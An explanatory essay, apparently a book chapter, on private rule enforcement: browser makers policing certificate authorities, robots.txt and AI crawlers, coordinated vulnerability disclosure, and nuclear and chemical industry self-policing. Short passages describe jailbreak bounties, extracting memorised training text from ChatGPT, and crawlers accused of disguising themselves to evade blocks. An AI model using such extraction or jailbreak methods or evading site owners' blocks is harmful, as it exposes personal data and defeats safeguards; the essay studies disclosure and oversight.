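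Symantec was a harder case than a small company that had caused a disaster, because it was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world and cutting it off overnight would have broken a large part of the web. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec employees had issued test certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates, though Symantec said that only 127 were faulty. Google decided to withdraw trust in stages, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, adopted a similar plan. In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and websites had until October 2018 to replace the last of their old certificates.

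In 2024 Entrust, a large American certificate authority, admitted that it had issued more than 26,000 certificates with a formatting error. It put off cancelling them because its customers would have struggled to replace them in time. The case involved no known attack, but in June, after a series of such failures and broken promises to improve, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its certificate business to its competitor Sectigo in early 2025. Chrome continued to accept older Entrust certificates until they expired. This gave websites time to switch, which made it practical for Google to punish a large authority without punishing all its customers.

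### The fight over certificate lifetimes

These cases show that browser makers can punish a breach. A dispute over how long certificates should last is better evidence that browser makers can make certificate authorities accept a rule the authorities oppose. A certificate remains valid after its web address changes hands or someone steals its key, unless the authority cancels it. Browsers check for cancellations unreliably but always check the expiry date, so a shorter lifetime limits how long such a certificate can be misused. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 825 days with the support of both browser makers and authorities.

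In 2019 Google proposed limiting certificates to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported it, but of the 33 certificate authorities, 20 voted against, 11 voted for and two abstained. The rules require support from two thirds of the authorities that vote yes or no, so the ballot failed. In February 2020 Apple announced that, from September, its devices would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. No authority could sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone, so 398 days became the limit for everyone. Google and Mozilla adopted it too, and the forum wrote it into its rules that summer.

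Few private rules have been shown so clearly to constrain the organizations they cover. Most certificate authorities had voted on the record against a shorter certificate lifetime, but within a year they were complying with it.

In 2025 Apple proposed a further cut in certificate lifetimes, and this time nobody voted against it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records votes in favour from 25 certificate authorities and all four participating browser makers, with five authorities abstaining. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* sets out the schedule.

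| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Certificate authorities had their own reasons to agree. Renewal software had become common, and some authorities sell services that automate renewal. But they also knew from 2020 that Apple could act alone, and they would have had less influence over the timetable if they had voted no. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that they all wanted the change.

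### Is this rule by a few large companies?

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla cast every browser vote in 2025. Chrome has about two thirds of the world's browser users. The people who run websites have no vote, although by 2029 they will have to renew certificates about eight times a year instead of once. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. A certificate authority that Google rejects can publicly argue for it to change its mind, but cannot appeal to an independent body.

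Defenders of the system point to its openness. After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, public logs of certificates that anyone can add to but nobody can secretly delete from. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that are missing from these logs. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never ordered, and Ayer used them to find unauthorized certificates from Symantec. Mozilla also asks authorities to explain each mistake on a public website, where anyone can question them. Entrust's critics, many of whom had no connection with a browser maker, challenged its explanations there for months before Google acted.

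This is a good answer to the charge that browser makers might invent offences to hurt a competitor, but a weaker one to the complaint about who sets the rules and the penalties. The logs can prove that Entrust issued faulty certificates, but not that losing its business was the right punishment. Website owners can read the whole debate about 47-day certificates, but they have no say in the result.

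European legislators have tried to limit browser makers' power over certificate authorities. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that EU governments have approved, though browser makers may still take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that an earlier draft would stop browsers from acting against a bad authority. There is a case for limiting browser makers' power because they answer to no electorate, but a government that protects its own authorities from removal could recreate the danger that DigiNotar posed.

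### The rules for AI crawlers

AI companies already face an internet standard that no browser maker enforces. They collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy the pages. A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want, and the pages they should avoid, in a public file called robots.txt. The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed this in 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. RFC 9309 warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores the file can still copy the pages.

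Search engines had a reason to respect robots.txt, because they needed websites to list and websites wanted the visitors they sent. AI has weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 percent when it didn't. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Many sites have responded by restricting AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these restrictions in robots.txt grew from almost none to cover more than 5 percent of the text in large web collections, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

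Studies disagree on how well AI crawlers obey robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study that found moderate compliance and another that found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared bots' behaviour under rules ranging from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site, and found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that serve search-engine marketers obeyed most often, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots differed widely.

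These results are less contradictory than they look. A well-known company has some reason to follow the rules when its crawler gives the company's real name, because site owners can complain. But some of the violations in the first study came from bots that posed as someone else's, so a site owner may not know whom to blame. This makes the rule hard to enforce, as it is with forged packets. The measurements also suggest that crawlers are least likely to obey the strictest restrictions, which are the ones that matter to a publisher who wants to keep its work out of a model.

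Some websites now rely on an intermediary to block crawlers instead. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. The next month it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler to get around such blocks, which Perplexity denied. But according to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find.

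Robots.txt lets a site tell a crawler to stay away, but it doesn't let the site specify what the crawler's owner may do with the pages it copies. In 2025 the IETF set up an AI Preferences working group to agree on a vocabulary for this, so that a publisher could, for example, allow search engines but refuse AI training. A second document would specify how to attach these preferences to a page. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) gives a fairly hopeful account of a two-day meeting that July, when the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus on the vocabulary.

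The consensus did not hold. A last call for objections failed, and by spring 2026 the chairs were cutting contentious terms to get agreement on a bare minimum, according to notes on the IETF group's website. In minutes published by the IETF (2026), co-chair Mark Nottingham complained that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The group's status page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, listed August 2026 as the target for both documents. That month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its text did not reflect the group's consensus.

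Rough consensus works best when everyone needs an agreement and cares less about what the agreement says. Two email providers both lose if they can't settle on a format. An AI company that wants training data loses little if publishers never get a clear way to refuse, so it has less reason to compromise, like the advertisers in the Do Not Track group. Nottingham has also reminded participants that they are not building a way to enforce the standard. Even when the vocabulary is finished, the companies that run the crawlers will decide whether to respect it.

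## Why do security researchers and software makers keep to disclosure deadlines?

Software makers could once leave a security flaw unfixed for years after a researcher reported it, just as crawler companies can ignore robots.txt. Most large makers now expect the researcher to publish after a fixed number of days, whether or not a fix exists. Engineers call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the maker about the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The practice spread among competing companies and independent researchers without a law requiring it.

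### The quarrel over publishing flaws

After a self-copying program crippled thousands of computers in 1988, the American military's research agency founded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to handle reports of security problems. The centre passed reports of flaws to software makers and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Makers had little reason to hurry, because customers didn't complain about flaws they had never heard of. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. This "full disclosure" got makers' attention, but attackers also learned about flaws before users could protect themselves.

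Some makers took legal action against researchers who disclosed flaws. In 2005 Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn within hours of his conference talk about a flaw in its routers, although it had already issued a fix. Lynn settled and agreed not to discuss the flaw further.

By then a compromise had existed for nearly five years. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if the software maker had no fix. Neither camp was satisfied. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that criminals don't need 45 days, so the delay helped them. But he also thought CERT/CC could hardly please both sides.

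### One disclosure from report to publication

Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' software since 2014, keeps a public list of its open reports. One entry on Google Project Zero's list concerns a flaw in Apple's macOS, which the team reported on 30 October 2026. The list gives the product and a deadline of 28 January 2027 but no technical details. Such a case normally goes through these steps:

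1. The researcher privately sends the maker a technical description of the flaw, with the deadline.
2. The maker's engineers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. They write a fix, test it, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
4. The flaw gets a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
5. The maker releases the fix with a notice that usually credits the researcher.
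6. The researcher publishes the details.

The publication date depends on when the software maker releases a fix. Google Project Zero (2019) states in its reports that the details become public 30 days after a fix if the fix arrives before the deadline, and otherwise at the deadline. If Apple has a deadline of 28 January and releases a fix on 15 December, Project Zero will publish on 14 January. If Apple has released nothing by 28 January, Project Zero will publish that day.

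A software maker can't put off the deadline by refusing to answer. A researcher who gets no reply can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the maker. It then plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact.

### Deadlines, standards and rewards

No authority sets the number of days. Each finder chooses its own, and some are stricter than others. The security company VulnCheck, for example, gives makers 120 days and, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, never grants an extension.

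| Finder or coordinator | Usual time before publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier or later for active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, or flaws that require changing a standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after an earlier fix | A short extension if a fix is imminent, 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |

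Project Zero has changed its rules several times. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google added a 14-day grace period the next month. Later changes were mostly meant to help users. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even if a fix came early, and in 2021 it switched to the 30-day delay that ITPro described in *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Since July 2025 it has also named the maker and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that companies that build the product into their own know to expect a fix (Willis, 2025).

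The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a maker should receive reports of flaws and publish notices about them. It gives both sides a common procedure but doesn't set a deadline. Many makers also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for reports. Some of these programmes forbid researchers to publish without the maker's consent, and a researcher who accepts such terms can no longer threaten to publish. VulnCheck refuses to take part in such programmes.

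Legal safe harbours have reduced the risk of a lawsuit like the one Lynn faced. A maker that offers one promises not to sue researchers who follow its testing rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main American hacking law for good-faith security research.

### Why the bargain holds

A software maker cannot hide a missed deadline, because the researcher knows whether a fix exists and is about to publish the flaw. A rule binds, as described earlier, when *p* × *c* > *g*, and here the chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1. The harm to the maker, *c*, can be high because customers learn that they are exposed when attackers do. The gain, *g*, is only the saving from fixing the flaw later or never.

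Researchers can carry out their threat to publish a flaw with little harm to themselves, and doing so may make their name. A browser maker that punishes a certificate company, by contrast, inconveniences its own users. A researcher can also act alone, and a maker that ignores one report doesn't release other makers from their deadlines. Project Zero deals with the same companies repeatedly, so they would soon notice if it were bluffing, and its treatment of Microsoft in 2015 showed that it wasn't.

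Researchers also have reasons to wait. A researcher who publishes early can lose a bounty and the maker's cooperation, and colleagues may blame the researcher for any attacks that follow. A researcher who waits still gets credit for the discovery, unless someone else publishes it first.

### Does publication speed up fixes?

The best-known evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated that publishing a flaw made the software's maker 137 percent more likely to release a fix. Publishing at once brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. This is consistent with CERT/CC's deadline having an effect, though Arora and colleagues suggest that its contacts with makers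 and its technical analysis may explain the difference.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that plotted the study's data for 2001 to 2003, found that a simple comparison of public and private flaws did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds fixes. Such a comparison can mislead, because researchers may keep the most dangerous flaws private and makers fix those first. The study's original estimate adjusted for severity, but it is reliable only if it also adjusted for every other important difference between the two groups.

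The study also measured the effect of publication but not of the threat to publish. If a maker releases a fix on day 40 because CERT/CC will publish on day 45, the study counts the flaw as one fixed before it was public, so the comparison may understate the deadline's effect. The threat depends on publication hurting makers, and it seems to. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a maker's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and fell further if there was no fix.

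In its 2020 announcement, which Security Magazine quotes, Project Zero wrote that makers took 90 days or less to fix 97.7 percent of the flaws it reported. It later said that the average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures don't show how fast the same makers would have worked without a deadline. Most of them are also large companies with security staff and a reputation to protect, so their record is weak evidence of how a small maker of cheap cameras would respond.

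Publicity seems to have less effect on the companies that use the software. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing working attack code before a fix gave criminals a head start but didn't make companies treat the flaw as urgent. This is an argument against publishing attack code early, and it doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied software makers.

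### Flaws that never reach the maker

The deadline begins only when someone reports a flaw, and some finders would rather sell it. Brokers buy unreported flaws and resell them to governments for spying. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones. These buyers want the flaw to stay unfixed, so neither they nor the sellers have any reason to tell the software maker.

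Governments also find flaws and keep them secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a Windows flaw for years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A disclosure deadline can't help in such a case, since it binds only software makers and can't require their customers to install a fix.

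The threat of publication also fails against makers with no reputation to lose or no staff to write a fix. A company that has gone out of business, or that sells home routers under a new name every year, loses nothing when a researcher publishes. Its customers are worse off, because attackers now know about a flaw that no one will repair.

### When governments want to know first

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give details of unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the maker. These limits remove most of researchers' power to pressure makers by threatening to publish, and the reporting rule gives the government information it could use for spying.

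China's industry ministry penalised Alibaba Cloud even though the company had followed the private norm. In November 2021, one of the company's engineers privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers to report flaws to the authorities only if attackers are already exploiting them. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Those who don't can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. Researchers remain free to publish. During negotiations over the law, dozens of security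 experts warned that a government store of unfixed flaws would attract spies. Researchers can't make sure that products keep getting security updates, but from December 2027 the act will require makers to supply them for a product's support period, normally at least five years.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, the disclosure of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, broke down just before it was complete. The security firm Calif had reported the flaw, which could let a stranger take over a web server, in August. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. The security company Wiz reported it two weeks later.

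A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew of a practical attack, and the security team, a mix of volunteers and paid developers who decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. After Calif and OpenAI sent their reports, the developers finished the fix in 71 days, having put it off for about two years. Outside pressure probably helped, but so did proof that the flaw was dangerous and funding for people to work on it full time.

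Many people had to keep the PHP flaws secret, because the PHP project publishes source code that other organisations package for users. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) says the fix had to pass through several versions of the Linux operating system and their offshoots, while the team also worked with cloud hosts and firewall companies. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack. The team brought the release forward by a day.

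Even then, Chainguard shipped the fix more than six hours before everyone else. The company, which sells secured versions of free software, had received the fix early on condition that it kept quiet. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. The release protected Chainguard's own customers, but attackers could study the fix to work out the flaw while other users were still waiting for theirs. A project can punish such a breach by denying the company early notice next time, but only after the information has been released.

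The result was better than many people feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported attempted attacks from 17 October, but the PHP Foundation found no working attack among those circulating on the evening of the 20th. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted.

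But many servers may stay exposed. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15 percent) on versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI makes the choice of deadline harder. Maintainers need more time because they receive more reports, many of them worthless. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between July and mid-October the PHP team published 15 flaws, closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person checks each one and writes or reviews every fix.

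Waiting has also become more dangerous because an attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaw. If the daily chance of this were one in a thousand, the chance over 90 days would be about 9 percent. If better tools raised the daily chance to one in a hundred, the 90-day chance would be about 60 percent, and even a 45-day deadline would leave a 36 percent chance. The simultaneous reports from Calif and OpenAI suggest that such coincidences are now plausible. AI also helps attackers use a released fix to find the flaw it repairs, so the 30 days that Project Zero gives users to install the fix protect them less than they did in 2021.

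Anthropic responded in April 2026 by limiting access to Claude Mythos, its best flaw-finding model, to roughly 50 organisations, mostly makers of important software, so that they could repair their products first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as much like the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged. The restriction gives defenders a head start only until someone else builds a comparable model. It also left small projects dependent on those organisations until Anthropic let its partners share their findings more widely, a change reported in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

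### Flaws in the mathematics

Sometimes there is no single maker to warn. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

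They followed the private half of the norm but, with good reason, announced no date for publishing the details. A deadline puts pressure on a maker that can issue a fix, but here the remedy is for everyone to switch to newer standards, which takes years in many organisations. Publishing after 90 days would mostly harm people who could not have finished by then. CERT/CC's policy already makes an exception for flaws that require changing a standard. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

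Because of the secrecy, though, outside experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first. The American government also has conflicting interests, since the NSA both protects government networks and breaks foreign codes. Nothing suggests that the NSA is exploiting these weaknesses, and it publicly urged a faster switch on 2 December. But without a disclosure date, no one outside the companies and the governments they have informed can hold them to an eventual explanation.

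### Does it work for flaws in AI models?

Researchers have already followed the 90-day rule for a flaw in an AI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found they could make ChatGPT reproduce its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also warned that a developer can block one method of extracting memorised text without removing that text from the model.

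AI models differ from ordinary software mainly in how hard their faults are to fix. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the few that cause a given fault. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter around it, but a slightly different request may still succeed, and a stricter filter may block harmless questions. Distributing a fix is easier, at least when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because one change there protects every user. If the model has been released for download, the developer can't recall the copies.

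*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would fill in a standard form describing the flaw, the affected system and how to reproduce the problem. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security, with safe harbours so that careful testers don't risk a lawsuit or a closed account. A coordination centre, something like CERT/CC, would pass each report to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. None of this would make a model's flaws easy to fix.

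AI developers have accepted parts of this. Google's AI bounty programme of October 2025 pays up to 30,000 dollars for security flaws but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), which users are supposed to report through the product itself. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to 25,000 dollars for jailbreaks that reliably defeated their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not threaten to publish their findings if the company did not act.

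For the most dangerous flaws, the threat to publish would be weak even without a contract. A responsible researcher who knows how to get bioweapon instructions out of a model won't publish the method on day 90, and the developer knows that. Testers of gene synthesis companies face the same difficulty in deciding whether to name the suppliers that failed. A researcher could still announce that a flaw exists and how long the developer has known about it, much as Project Zero now does within a week of each report. That would put some pressure on the developer without giving attackers the method, but outsiders would need an independent tester to tell them whether the flaw was serious.

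## What did self-policing achieve in nuclear power and chemicals?

The companies that run American nuclear plants have policed one another since 1979. They keep their inspection results from the public, whereas software makers meet disclosure deadlines because researchers will otherwise publish the flaws. American chemical makers set up their own safety programme about ten years after the nuclear companies, at first without inspectors. Each programme followed a disaster for which people blamed the whole industry, but only the nuclear one has a reputation for success.

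### Inspection behind closed doors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. Within the year, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that each company licensed to run a plant was a hostage of every other.

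INPO's members pay for it and elect its board. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants and can close them.)

To evaluate a plant, INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities visit it, watch shifts at work, and check equipment and records. They present their findings to the company's chief executive at a closed meeting, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president has shown the chief executives one another's ratings by name. INPO also monitors data from every plant between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said that it writes up an "area for improvement" when an evaluation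 or the monitoring reveals a large enough gap.

A poor evaluation can also cost money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The engineer Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every operator help pay for a large accident at any plant. But in 1979 operators could owe at most $5 million per reactor, so utilities probably worried more about public reaction and new regulation.

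### Peach Bottom

The best-known case of INPO's pressure is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a confidential letter in January 1988, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they rated it 5, and Pate told the utility's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Pate met the chief executive privately in April 1986, and that autumn the rating improved to 4. The company wrote improvement plans and hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional.

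The engineers found operators asleep on duty and told the company's managers, to no effect. They then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When INPO's team presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

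Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board, blaming top management and calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, senior NRC officials, and the utility's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which had required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover since 1984. Within months the utility's president resigned and its chief executive retired. The reactors restarted in 1989.

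INPO's letter probably helped to remove the company's leaders, but its low ratings and private warnings had failed to fix the plant in more than two years before the shutdown. Its evaluators also underestimated the plant's problems, raising its rating five months before the NRC closed it. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom the shutdown came first, and it made INPO's criticism much harder for the board to ignore. Philadelphia Electric also faced pressure from two co-owners, Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power, which sued it over the shutdown, as Chief Judge Gerry recounts in a 1989 decision.

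### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2000 about 88 percent. A typical reactor's automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year to less than one. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. According to INPO, even a simple emergency shutdown costs about 10 million dollars, so its advice often saves its members money, and utilities might have followed some of it without any pressure.

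It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare with. In the same years, the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running, and large companies began buying plants from small ones.

Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, an INPO member's plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

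No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, but how strongly this suggests that reactors became safer depends on the risk in 1979. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 years combined. If each had a one in 5,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of seeing none would be about 41 percent even without any improvement. If the annual risk was one in 500, that chance would be about one in 8,000, and the absence of meltdowns would be strong evidence that something had made reactors safer, though not that INPO was the cause.

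INPO's secrecy makes its effect still harder to judge. Its defenders say, plausibly, that plant staff speak more openly when their words stay private. But people who lived near the Peach Bottom plant in 1986 had no way to know that INPO's inspectors had given it their lowest rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse to release safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Without public ratings, independent researchers can't check whether highly rated plants have fewer accidents, so the public has to trust INPO's judgement of its own members.

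### A chemical code without inspectors

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, hurt the shared reputation of chemical makers, as Three Mile Island had hurt that of utilities. Barnett and King measured this effect in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They tracked the share prices of other chemical companies for five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, adjusting for each share's normal movement. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, the average loss was about 1.1 percent.

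The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by launching Responsible Care in the late 1980s and making it compulsory for members. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to dealing with neighbours. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required goals but left each company to set its own. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by saving paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

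Responsible Care seems to have repaired the industry's reputation. After it began, the losses that Barnett and King measured at other companies following an accident became negligible, because accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think this happened because members told their neighbours about risks in advance and helped one another respond to accidents. But companies that lose little from a competitor's accident have less interest in its safety, so the improvement also weakened a reason for self-policing.

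### Did members pollute less or have fewer accidents?

King and Lenox based their finding that members cleaned up no faster than non-members on reports to the government from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one statistical model, but the difference was not significant in another that compared each company with itself over time. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half in those years, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

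Membership was voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own emissions. Researchers can then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants outside the programme.

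Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equal to about four years of cuts at the average plant's rate of 4 percent a year. However, in an earlier version with fewer plants, they generally found no significant effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some calculations. The method also assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. There is good evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but it is less certain that the program increased pollution.

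The same two economists found better results for accidents in *Does industry self‐regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up by then.

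Companies' self-interest may explain why the programme helped with accidents but not pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

### What outside certification changed

Critics had long wanted outsiders to check the companies' compliance. Li and colleagues describe a 1998 test in which campaigners asked members' plants for information that Responsible Care required them to share. Only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to Lenox's research by citing a new management system and outside verification of a new security programme. The association went further and required every member to be certified by independent auditors from 2005 and recertified every three years.

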